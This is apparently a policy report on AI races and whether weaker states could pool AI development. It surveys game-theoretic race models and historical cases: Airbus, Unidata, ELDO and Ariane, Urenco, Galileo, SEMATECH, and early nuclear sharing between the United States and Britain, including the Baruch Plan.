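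Four historical cases illustrate the model, one for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. In one, the US Air Force believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. A single case per combination shows that the model's explanation is possible, but it is only a weak test.

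The missile case does show that a mistaken estimate can affect a race. In the three-developer example, a leader that wrongly believed the runner-up was at 0.95 instead of 0.8 would cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.1. A coalition could lead it to make this mistake by announcing an ambitious joint project and never finishing it.

### What a bigger lead does not guarantee

In these models, the leader's only useful option is to use its lead for safety. A real company could also use it to win customers or get further ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats a lead as time to respond, because a follower has to close the gap first. That time is useful only if the leader slows down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on artificial general intelligence, points out that safety researchers need time with each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each one.

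The leader may also be wrong about the risk. Suppose it absorbs the runner-up and takes precautions it thinks are complete, but they are only 70% effective. The chance of disaster is then 30% instead of zero, and the merger has removed a rival whose researchers might have noticed the mistake.

Armstrong and colleagues' most serious omission is what the winner does with its power. They count only disasters, so a safe AI in the hands of a tyrant counts as a success for the tyrant and a partial success for everyone else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could come to rule over the others. They also think a race could start a war, as states begin to fear that the balance of power is shifting.

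As a rough illustration, suppose the third-place developer in the example expects an unchallenged leader to treat it so badly that its enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9. After the leader absorbs the runner-up, safety is then 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, instead of 1. That is still better than 0.4, but the third developer's payoff falls from 0.2 to less than 0.06. A middle power in that position could reasonably prefer the riskier race.

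Theft can also erase a lead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that others may copy, steal or independently rediscover AI capabilities, unlike conquered territory. If the third developer stole enough to go from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety after the merger would drop from 1 to 0.2. So the case for widening the leader's advantage depends heavily on how well the leader guards its models.

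### A laggard that gambles

In the unpublished draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. Each deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster, and the laggard can win without catching up first.

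If enmity is low, or the laggard's technology is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and catching up would make the race more dangerous. But if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win, the laggard deploys early and runs the full risk. Catching up would then reduce the danger, because the laggard could deploy something equally powerful that it understood better. This never happens in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because the top developer always wins when capabilities are public.

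The draft's three-state examples come close to the situation of a coalition. The safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards when enmity is low or the laggards are weak, and a three-way tie when enmity is high and the laggards are capable. In intermediate cases, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Pooling that brings a desperate challenger level with the leader might therefore reduce the risk, as might helping the leader get so far ahead that the challenger gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn third countries against drawing strong conclusions from this, and think that reducing enmity may work better than managing the gap between leader and challenger.

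They also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, the laggard does not deploy its best technology if doing so carries more than about a 17% chance of disaster. Lowering that chance from 18% to 16% makes it willing to deploy, which raises the overall risk. Improvements large enough to make the technology safe still help, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, since the states may be deploying anyway. Sharing a partial safety solution with a rival could therefore encourage it to deploy when it would otherwise have waited.

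### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

A leader could also offer a laggard knowledge in return for not racing. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*, another unpublished draft. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes an older one to the laggard. In exchange, the laggard does no research of its own and gives up any chance of being first to a transformative AI. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

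The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research, and the leader is sure of being first. Both also benefit from fewer accidents, since only one of them is testing new systems.

The deal often works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. Higher stakes can help. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader was unwilling to share at any gap.

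Paying the laggard to stop racing sometimes fails because of a commitment problem. The laggard falls further behind while it collects the money, which makes it harder to resume racing if the leader cheats. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing. The draft compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

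For a middle power, renting access to the leader's model is probably more like receiving money than knowledge, because its engineers learn little about how to build such a model.

Pooling could make a knowledge-sharing deal possible. In the example above, the leader offers nothing to weaker states that are three discoveries behind. If they pool and close the gap to two, the leader has a reason to share with them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, narrowing the gap would only make the leader more reckless. The models differ in whether the two sides can make a deal that each will keep. Stafford and Trager find that some deals hold even if the laggard can hide its research or the leader can hide its discoveries, but they study each problem separately.

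### Slowing down together

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines whether competitors would slow down without such a deal. It models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, a leader may pause from a position of strength, and a laggard may be tempted to cut corners to close the gap.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's model is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race, or they can *pace*, meaning that they advance no faster than safety does. Under pacing, a firm that is ahead may stop and let its rival catch up. This adds no risk, because the rival isn't advancing the frontier.

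Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, firms can't sustain permanent pacing if the disaster rate is below 0.5. Above 1, it no longer makes sense for a firm to race regardless of what its rival does. Between 0.5 and 1, firms may end up either racing or pacing. At 0.9, both would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.340 instead of 0.345. This small loss is enough to stop the leader from slowing down first.

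Pacing is also harder when firms can hide what they have built. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, it can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing may then last only if the delay before rivals see that progress is short enough. Firms that can respond to each other need to see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, but the developers in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other.

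### Results that hold across the models

Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged in the models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their respective colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh don't measure enmity directly, and their closest equivalent, how much a rival's progress cuts into a firm's profits, works differently. In the simplest version of their model, a bigger cut makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk because racing is less profitable for both firms. Still, a coalition that the leader and the challenger see as hostile is probably more dangerous than an equally capable one that they trust.

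There is no similar agreement about the effects of the size of the lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower lead reduces safety. But it can increase safety when a capable laggard would otherwise gamble, and it can give a leader a reason to share knowledge. A government that supports or opposes pooling because it evens up the race is assuming something about how the laggard will behave.

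None of these models includes a coalition whose members can leave. Each treats a competitor as a single player with one level of capability and one of safety, whereas a joint project would have several governments arguing over both.

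## What happened when weaker states and firms pooled technology against a leader?

From the 1960s onwards, European states and companies pooled resources against an American lead in airliners, computers, rockets, uranium enrichment and satellite navigation. American chipmakers did the same in 1987, when Japan was ahead. These efforts all pooled capabilities, so they are weak evidence about safety arrangements but a fair guide to whether a joint AI project would hold together.

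### Airliners

In the late 1960s, the American firms Boeing and McDonnell Douglas dominated the Western market for large jets. European manufacturers each built their own models, in numbers too small to compete. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of developing Boeing's 747 at $1–2 billion, roughly $10–20 billion in today's money.

France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to plan a joint aircraft, the A300. Britain pulled out two years later, partly because the British engine maker Rolls-Royce saw better prospects in an American airliner, the Lockheed TriStar. France and West Germany went ahead, and Spain joined in 1971. The governments lent most of the development money and expected the companies to repay it from sales.

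The British withdrawal did less damage than it might have, because the British wing maker, Hawker Siddeley, stayed on as a contractor. In 1978 Boeing tried to draw British industry away again by offering it work on the wings of the new 757. Britain instead rejoined Airbus with a fifth of the consortium, so Boeing failed to split the coalition. Boeing did win British Airways as a customer for the 757, which the airline bought with Rolls-Royce engines.

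According to Tan and colleagues, France handled the aircraft's avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail sections. The work was divided partly by national share, but Roger Béteille, the French engineer who ran the technical side, also gave companies the parts they already made well. He chose American engines, which helped sales in the United States and gave General Electric a reason to want the aircraft to succeed.

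State-owned airlines, above all Air France, placed the first orders for the Airbus A300, but too few to keep the factories busy, and by 1977 finished aircraft were standing unsold. Then Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, borrowed four rent-free for six months, liked them and ordered 23. The A300 was cheap to run because it was a wide aircraft with only two engines, while its American rivals had three or four. The captive market was enough for Airbus to produce a working aircraft, but it needed a good one to sell to other airlines.

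The US government opposed the subsidies to Airbus but never tried to stop US airlines from buying its planes. A 1992 agreement capped direct state support at a third of development costs. After that deal broke down, a long World Trade Organization case ended with US tariffs on European goods in 2019 and a truce in 2021. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, thirty-six years after the original 1967 agreement.

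### Computers

Europe's computer makers faced an even larger leader, IBM. In the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2005), former executives of ICL, the main British manufacturer, recall that the company's total revenue was smaller than IBM's research budget. After the US government blocked the sale of a powerful American computer to the French atomic energy authority, France started a national computer plan, the Plan Calcul, which created a company called CII.

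CII of France, Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands formed Unidata in 1973 to sell a common range of computers, with each partner developing some of the models. In 1975, as Time reported, the French government gave up on its plan and approved a merger between CII and Honeywell Bull, the Paris-based subsidiary of the American firm Honeywell. The alliance collapsed without CII.

The merger suited several influential parties better than the alliance did. France got majority control of a company with an established customer base and access to American technology. The electrical group CGE, one of CII's industrial shareholders, competed with Siemens in other markets and had lobbied against the alliance. In *Checkup Time III*, a trade-press column of the time, Grosch also blamed Siemens' domination of the venture and the world economic slump for the alliance's failure.

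Three years before Unidata, Siemens showed little enthusiasm for European cooperation and meant to stay independent, according to hearing notes in the Council of Europe's *European Computer Industry* (1970).

Peter Hall, an ICL executive, thinks computers failed where Airbus succeeded because voters loved aeroplanes and ignored computers, so governments did not spend enough early on. Low spending is probably not the whole explanation. By Hall's figures, Germany spent £365 million on research support for its computer industry between 1967 and 1975, France £139 million from 1966 to 1975, and Britain £31 million over a similar period. Yet he doubts that France and Germany did any better than Britain, and IBM's market share ended up about where it began. He may still be right that the money came too late.

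A more convincing difference is that national airlines bought the joint aircraft, while ministries bought their own country's computers. Hall says ICL found it virtually impossible to sell to the public sector in France or Germany. Each computer firm therefore had a protected home market that let it survive without its partners but was too small to make it competitive.

Subsidies could also draw a firm out of a partnership. CII and ICL had worked on a joint range of computers in 1971, before Unidata, and ICL changed its data formats to suit CII. Their engineers signed a technical outline in July, but CII withdrew after securing another round of Plan Calcul funding.

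Computers were also harder to merge than aircraft. An airline could fly a Boeing and an Airbus side by side, but a computer customer's programs ran on only one family of machines. Moving customers to a joint product line meant rewriting their programs, and a customer who had to do that anyway might switch to IBM.

European manufacturers did better when they cooperated only on standards. In 1984 Bull (the successor to CII and Honeywell Bull), ICL and Siemens agreed to develop common software standards for Unix systems. The group, later called X/Open, had 21 member companies by 1990, including most of the world's big computer firms. Companies could join without giving up a product line, and each new member made the standards more useful to the others.

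It is less clear that France was wrong to leave Unidata, which might not have done as well as the merged company. The French state had to nationalise the merged company in 1982, but Bull's own company history describes it as the leading European computer manufacturer later that decade, with 45,000 employees.

### Two attempts at a European rocket

The European Launcher Development Organisation, or ELDO, began in the early 1960s with six European members and Australia, which provided the launch site. Its rocket, Europa, had a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. Italy was responsible for the test satellites, Belgium for ground guidance and the Netherlands for radio links.

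Europa's first stage generally worked, but the rest of the rocket failed, and it never put a satellite into orbit. ELDO's central staff could not fix the problems because they had little authority over the contractors. Each government hired and supervised the companies building its own part, and nobody had full responsibility for making the parts work together.

The estimated cost of the Europa rocket more than tripled between the start of the programme and 1966. Britain, which had agreed to pay nearly 40%, negotiated a smaller share and then announced in 1968 that it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments. British ministers saw little point in an expensive European rocket when they could buy American launches. The members cancelled Europa in 1973.

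That left France and West Germany with a communications satellite, Symphonie, and no way to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it on condition that they used it only for experiments and did not compete commercially with Intelsat, the American-led satellite network. American rockets launched two Symphonie satellites under those terms, in 1974 and 1975. The terms made it harder for other governments to argue that Europe could always buy a launch. In the usual French account, they made an independent launcher unavoidable, but that is probably too simple, since France had already wanted one for years.

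France organised the next rocket, Ariane, differently. It paid more than 60% of the cost and accepted most of the risk of a large overrun. The French space agency, CNES, managed the whole programme, and one company was responsible for assembling the rocket. The other governments agreed in July 1973 as part of a package that also gave West Germany a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle and Britain a maritime communications satellite.

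Ariane first flew successfully in December 1979, and in the 1990s it carried more than half of the world's commercial satellites. US decisions also helped Ariane. NASA had planned to phase out its older rockets and launch satellites on the space shuttle instead, but the shuttle stopped carrying commercial satellites after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

European governments still expected contracts roughly in proportion to what they paid into Ariane, so national shares of the work alone don't explain the failure of ELDO, the earlier European rocket programme. Such shares seem tolerable when one organisation can reject bad work and one member will cover funding shortfalls. They do raise costs, which hurt Ariane badly once SpaceX began reusing its rockets.

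### Uranium and navigation

Most nuclear reactors need *enriched* uranium, which has an increased proportion of one isotope. In 1970 the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium outside the communist countries, with a process that used enormous amounts of electricity. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges that needed far less electricity. That year they signed a treaty to combine their work in a company, Urenco, which they split into equal thirds.

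The same centrifuges can make material for bombs, so the treaty gave a committee of the three governments control over exports and the spread of the technology. Its decisions had to be unanimous. This slowed them down, most visibly when Dutch politicians objected to supplying Brazil in the 1970s, but it also meant that no partner had to fear the other two selling the technology over its objections.

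Urenco had nearby customers in the partners' own power companies. It gained others in 1974, when the American government stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were full. In 2010 Urenco opened a plant in the United States, in New Mexico, and it now has roughly a third of the world's enrichment capacity.

The partners failed to keep the technology to themselves. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The theft did lasting damage to other countries' security, though the commercial project survived.

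Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, competed with GPS, which the American military provided for free. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. Europeans worried about relying on a foreign military for a service that aircraft and power networks would soon depend on. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers with his concern that Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new American military signal, so the United States could not jam one without disrupting the other.

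The European Union went ahead with Galileo despite American opposition, and the two sides reached a deal in 2004. Europe moved its signal so that American forces could jam Galileo without jamming their own signals, and both sides adopted a common civilian signal that lets one receiver use both systems. The United States dropped its opposition once Europe had met the main American security concern.

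Funding problems caused Galileo more trouble than US opposition did. The plan relied on private companies to pay for most of the satellites in return for future revenue, but few customers would pay for a signal when GPS was free. The public-private partnership collapsed in 2007. The EU then took over the whole cost and set aside €3.4 billion from its common budget. Tan and colleagues blame the long delays on repeated budget limits and disagreements among member states. Initial services began in December 2016, about eight years late.

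Two of Galileo's partners lost access to parts of the project. China promised €200 million in 2003, but Europe gradually shut it out of the sensitive work, and China concentrated on its own system, BeiDou. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion but lost access to the secure government signal when it left the EU, though anyone in Britain can still use the open signal for free.

### What SEMATECH did to research spending

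American chipmakers had lost much of their market to Japanese rivals by the mid-1980s. In 1987 fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts its budget at about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the US Defense Department. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They also lent about 220 engineers to its technical staff of 400.

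SEMATECH tested equipment and improved manufacturing methods, which all its members needed. It did not design or sell chips, leaving members to compete on products. It also refused to admit foreign-owned firms, including an American subsidiary of Hitachi.

Irwin and Klenow asked whether the consortium made members do more research or let them do the same research more cheaply. A consortium that made everyone contribute should have raised total spending if firms had been neglecting research because rivals would copy it, but lowered spending if they had been duplicating each other's experiments.

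They used data on 71 firms to compare members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, controlling for each firm's past spending, its age and conditions in the industry that year. Membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales, even after counting the fees. Using a middle figure of 1.4%, they estimated that membership saved about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all firms in the sample.

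Their simplest formula also gives a rough estimate of how useful the pooled research was to each member. A typical member paid SEMATECH 1% of its sales, yet its total research spending, including the fee, fell by 1.4% of sales. It must therefore have cut its own research by about 2.4% of sales, or $2.40 for every $1 it paid in. SEMATECH spent about $28 for each $1 a member paid, because thirteen others paid too and the government doubled the total, so each dollar SEMATECH spent replaced less than nine cents of a member's own research. Without the subsidy, a $1 fee would have replaced about $1.20 of a member's own research, which is still a small gain.

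This makes the subsidy hard to defend, because the firms had a reason to share research without it. SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up its regular government funding.

The estimate is limited because the data cover only six of the fourteen members, firms chose whether to join, and the method can't detect an effect on the whole industry. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a chapter in a 2003 National Academies volume, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

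American chipmakers did recover, and one SEMATECH member called the consortium a key ingredient. But in the same years the dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and the market shifted from memory chips to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow suspect that these changes explain most of the recovery. SEMATECH's members were also weaker than Japan only in chips. As the trade agreement shows, their government was strong enough to put pressure on Japan, which no middle power can do to the United States today.

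SEMATECH had trouble keeping its benefits for members. At first, it made the equipment makers it helped wait a year before selling the results to outsiders, but it suspended the rule in 1991 after they objected. Meanwhile, it moved much of its budget from its own experiments to grants for equipment makers. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining about this change. The other eleven members continued, as the theory of clubs would predict when enough members still gain.

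### What collaboration costs

Defence economists often estimate the cost of joint projects with a *square-root rule*. If one country could develop an aircraft for a cost *C*, then *n* countries will spend about *C*√*n* in total, or *C*/√*n* each. For example, if an aircraft would cost one country €10 billion, four countries would spend about €20 billion in total, or €5 billion each.

| Partners | Total cost (€ billion) | Cost to each partner | Total if each built its own |
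|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| 9 | 30 | 3.3 | 90 |

Four partners double the total bill, but each pays half of what it would have paid alone. The extra money goes on negotiating requirements, duplicating test sites and choosing companies by location. The rule also implies that existing partners always save by admitting another, even though the project becomes more wasteful. Going from four partners to five raises the total from €20 billion to €22.4 billion but cuts each share from €5 billion to about €4.5 billion.

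The rule also implies that four equal partners who contribute €10 billion each, or €40 billion in total, get what a single country would get for €20 billion. A coalition therefore needs far more money than a unified rival to reach the same capability. This matters because, in the race models, pooling that falls just short of the leader can be worse than no pooling.

The usual evidence for the rule comes from military aircraft such as the three-nation Tornado and the four-nation Eurofighter. Officials and manufacturers compared the joint cost with an estimate of what one country would have spent alone. That estimate is a guess, because nobody built the national versions. The joint aircraft may also be more ambitious than a national one would have been, because each air force adds its own requirements.

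Hartley and Braddon (2014) found no evidence that development times for joint defence and aerospace projects depended on the number of partner nations, although more partners might be expected to cause more disputes and therefore delays. A comparison of Airbus with Boeing supported the same conclusion. Their sample was small and the data had problems, so they could easily have missed an effect. A project can also stay on schedule by spending more, so the square-root rule could still be right about cost. Even so, the finding is moderately good news for a coalition in a fast-moving field, where lost time may matter more than lost money.

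SEMATECH fits the rule poorly. With fourteen members, each unsubsidised $1 should have bought research worth √14, or about $3.70, to each member, but the estimate above was $1.20. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because a chipmaker needs only part of what a consortium studies, while partners in an aircraft project all want the aircraft. But the gap suggests that the rule overstates the benefit of pooling when members want different things.

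The rule also says nothing about whether the product works. ELDO's members shared the cost of a rocket that never reached orbit.

### How the cases fit the five conditions

The table shows how each case scores on the five conditions drawn earlier from alliance theory. ELDO and Ariane have separate rows because the same governments got opposite results from them.

| Project | Staying beats leaving | Small group or main payer | Contributions hard to withdraw | Members can check each other | Leader tolerates it or cannot punish it | Result |
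|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Mostly; Britain left and returned | Yes | Yes, specialised factories | Partly; partners hid their costs | Mostly; subsidy disputes | Caught up with the leader |
| ELDO | No, for Britain | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Failed |
| Ariane | Yes | Yes, France | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Led its market for years |
| Unidata | No, for France | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Collapsed in two years |
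| Urenco | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; missed the Khan theft | Yes | Lasting success |
| Galileo | Yes | Only after 2007 | Only after 2007 | Partly | Yes, after the 2004 deal | Works, but years late |
| SEMATECH | Mostly; three of fourteen left | Yes, the US government | Partly; two years' notice | Yes, fees set by formula | Yes | Cheaper research; wider effect unclear |

The first and third conditions best distinguish the failures from the successes. Britain and France both had alternatives and little to lose by leaving. Unidata failed even though it had only three members.

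The last condition is almost untested, because no leader in these cases tried very hard to stop the coalition. The US government argued about subsidies and signals, but it did not cut off Airbus' American engines. A US government willing to switch off its allies' AI models might also cut off the American chips that a rival project runs on. But refusing supply can backfire. American refusals or restrictions helped start the Plan Calcul, strengthened the argument for Ariane and sent customers to Urenco.

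An alliance can satisfy all five conditions and still build something that doesn't work or that nobody wants, because the conditions omit two things that mattered a great deal. ELDO and Ariane differed most in whether anyone had authority over the whole rocket. Airbus and Unidata differed in whether state customers would buy the joint product.

These scores also rely on hindsight. Knowing that Britain left ELDO makes it easy to call its reason to stay weak. And with seven rows and five conditions, some pattern was almost certain to appear.

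### The projects nobody remembers

Successful alliances are better remembered than failed ones. Researchers and politicians propose an "Airbus for AI", but few people outside the history of computing have heard of Unidata, which failed. Two of the cases here are failures, but the true proportion of failures is probably higher, because many alliances fell apart before they had a name. ICL's former executives describe several. Besides the abandoned computer range with CII, ICL held talks with Telefunken in 1972, which a new chief executive suspended, and with Nixdorf for eleven years, until Heinz Nixdorf died. In 1989, one of ICL's own divisions blocked a software venture with Olivetti.

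The successful projects also had time to develop. Airbus took seven years to get its first aircraft into service and almost thirty more to overtake Boeing. Urenco and Ariane each took six or seven years to produce anything to sell. Aircraft, rockets and centrifuges stayed useful for decades, so a late entrant could still find buyers. Tan and colleagues, who want governments to copy Airbus, acknowledge that AI developers release new models every few months and that their customers are far more numerous and scattered than airlines were. They also warn against giving each country a permanent quota of the work.

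Computing moved the fastest of the European industries here, and pooling did worst in it. In 1979 IBM announced a new range at between a quarter and a third of previous prices. ICL responded by starting to develop its own advanced chips, but Robb Wilmot cancelled the work after he took over the company in 1981. "Even if we become competitive, we will only be competitive for a microsecond," he said, according to the Computer Conservation Society. ICL used Fujitsu's chip technology instead, and its large computers became very profitable. Fujitsu bought most of ICL in 1990.

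## When has a dominant power shared its capability or accepted joint control?

The coalitions in those cases mostly built something of their own. Weaker states can also ask the leader to share what it already has or to put it under joint control. The United States has dealt with such requests since the 1940s, over atomic bombs, export rules and satellites. The five cases all involve the same leader and, after 1945, the same Soviet rival, so they are not really independent tests.

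### Britain loses its access to the bomb

Britain led the early work on the atomic bomb. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out how to make a uranium bomb, and by September Winston Churchill's government was the first to decide to build one. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had also warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else. However much he trusted a neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

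A year later the Americans had their own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, while Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, called the British research "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join the project.

Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms for cooperating on the atomic bomb in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling third parties about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists working on the same problem could share all their information, but the committee had to approve any exchange about the design and running of large plants. Britain also let the American president decide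 what commercial benefits it would get after the war.

In September 1944 the two leaders went further. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code name for the project, committed them to "full collaboration" after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. But Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this promise, according to Brown, and he died seven months later.

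Congress did not know about either agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act). The bill at first allowed some scientific exchange with other countries. While Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the final version made it a crime, punishable in some cases by death, to pass on restricted atomic data, whether civilian or military. The Act ended Britain's access, although British scientists had helped build the bomb.

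In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

Britain still had uranium the Americans wanted. It was receiving half of the shipments from the Belgian Congo, while the American programme was running short. Members of Congress were also unhappy to learn that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs. In January 1948, Britain agreed to give up the veto and much of the uranium in return for information in nine areas, which included health and safety and some reactor design but not weapon design. Two years later Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and talks on closer cooperation stopped.

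### Did British bombs or Sputnik reopen the door?

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first thermonuclear devices in 1957. In July 1958 the United States changed its law and signed an agreement to exchange weapon designs with Britain. One explanation is that Britain had shown it could develop nuclear weapons alone, so the Americans lost little by sharing and gained a useful partner. The other is that the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, frightened American leaders into pooling their efforts with Britain.

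The timing favours Sputnik as the explanation. Britain had been a nuclear power for five years but had gained very little American cooperation. After the launch, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts. Within three weeks of Sputnik he was in Washington, where Eisenhower promised to seek the change in the law, which took nine months.

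But Sputnik alarmed all of America's allies, and Britain got a much better deal than the rest. The 1958 amendment, still in the U.S. Code under *Access to Restricted Data*, allows the United States to exchange weapons information only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The responsible congressional committee explained that a few test explosions would not be enough. Within a year, Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey also had agreements, but more restricted ones. Canada had been a partner since 1943 and was at least as trustworthy as Britain, but it had no weapons programme.

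The United States probably expanded nuclear cooperation when it did because of Sputnik, and Britain probably qualified because of its own nuclear capability. Even before Sputnik, Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act unreasonable, and Brown notes that in 1956 the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans as Britain's nuclear bombers came into service. Capability alone was not enough, since France tested a bomb in 1960 and got no comparable agreement. Washington trusted France less and did not want to encourage more nuclear powers.

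The United States helped Britain with nuclear weapons once Britain's own programme was advanced enough to matter. This fits Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing model, except that the model has the recipient give up its own research, whereas Britain had to continue its weapons programme to qualify for help.

The agreement produced results quickly. The Americans described nine of their weapons, and Britain adapted one of the designs for its own bombers. The Americans also learned from the British, whose knowledge of some techniques seems to have surprised them. But the exchange depended on presidential approvals, and there were no new ones for several years after 1965, so the discussions stopped or stayed within the old limits.

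Britain never recovered its veto. American bombers had been based in Britain since 1948, and in 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had to stop President Truman from promising to get British consent before using atomic weapons. *A matter of joint decision* describes the agreement that replaced the veto in June 1958, which set out a procedure for consultation before anyone used American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces carrying American warheads.

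### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States also offered to give up all its bombs. The offer began with a report by a committee under Acheson and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could openly run a peaceful uranium plant and then turn it to making bombs. It wanted an international body to own the dangerous plants and mines. That body would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

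Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns or manages all dangerous activities, including uranium mines | Each state keeps its own mines and plants |
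| Inspection | The authority's inspectors search for secret work | None in the first draft; periodic inspection in a 1947 version |
| Sanctions | Fixed penalties for offences such as making a bomb or seizing a plant | States punish offenders under their own laws; the Security Council deals with states |
| Veto | No veto over punishment for violations | Permanent members of the Security Council keep their veto |
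| Order of steps | Controls start working, then the United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | States ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, while committees work out controls |

The order of steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would first destroy its atomic bombs, its only advantage over a much larger Soviet army, and then hope that the Soviet Union, a closed country, was not building its own in secret. If it was, it could veto any punishment.

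Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to start by letting foreigners survey its uranium deposits and inspect its industry, which would also have helped the US Air Force identify targets. It would have had to stop its own bomb project, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union had reason to doubt that its views on when the controls were working would be considered fairly, since the Soviet bloc had two of the twelve seats on the UN commission handling the plan. Even if the United States scrapped its bombs, it would still know how to make more.

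Both sides faced a commitment problem, because whoever moved first would be worse off if the other side then stopped. In principle they could have exchanged smaller steps, such as opening one region to inspectors for every few bombs destroyed. But the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, and once inspectors had seen a factory, their knowledge of its location couldn't be taken back.

The two governments may not have wanted a deal anyway. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks, and Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project the previous August. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a more open American approach would have changed Stalin's mind. If Holloway is right, a better sequence would have made little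 difference. Barton Bernstein, in "The Quest for Security" (1974), argues that neither side would take the risks the other required.

The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### NATO allies get a say instead of a share

By the late 1950s the United States had nuclear weapons across Western Europe. Allied aircraft and missiles would carry some of them in a war, but American soldiers guarded the warheads and only the president could release them. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Britain and France were building their own, and American officials worried that West Germany would not accept second-class status for ever.

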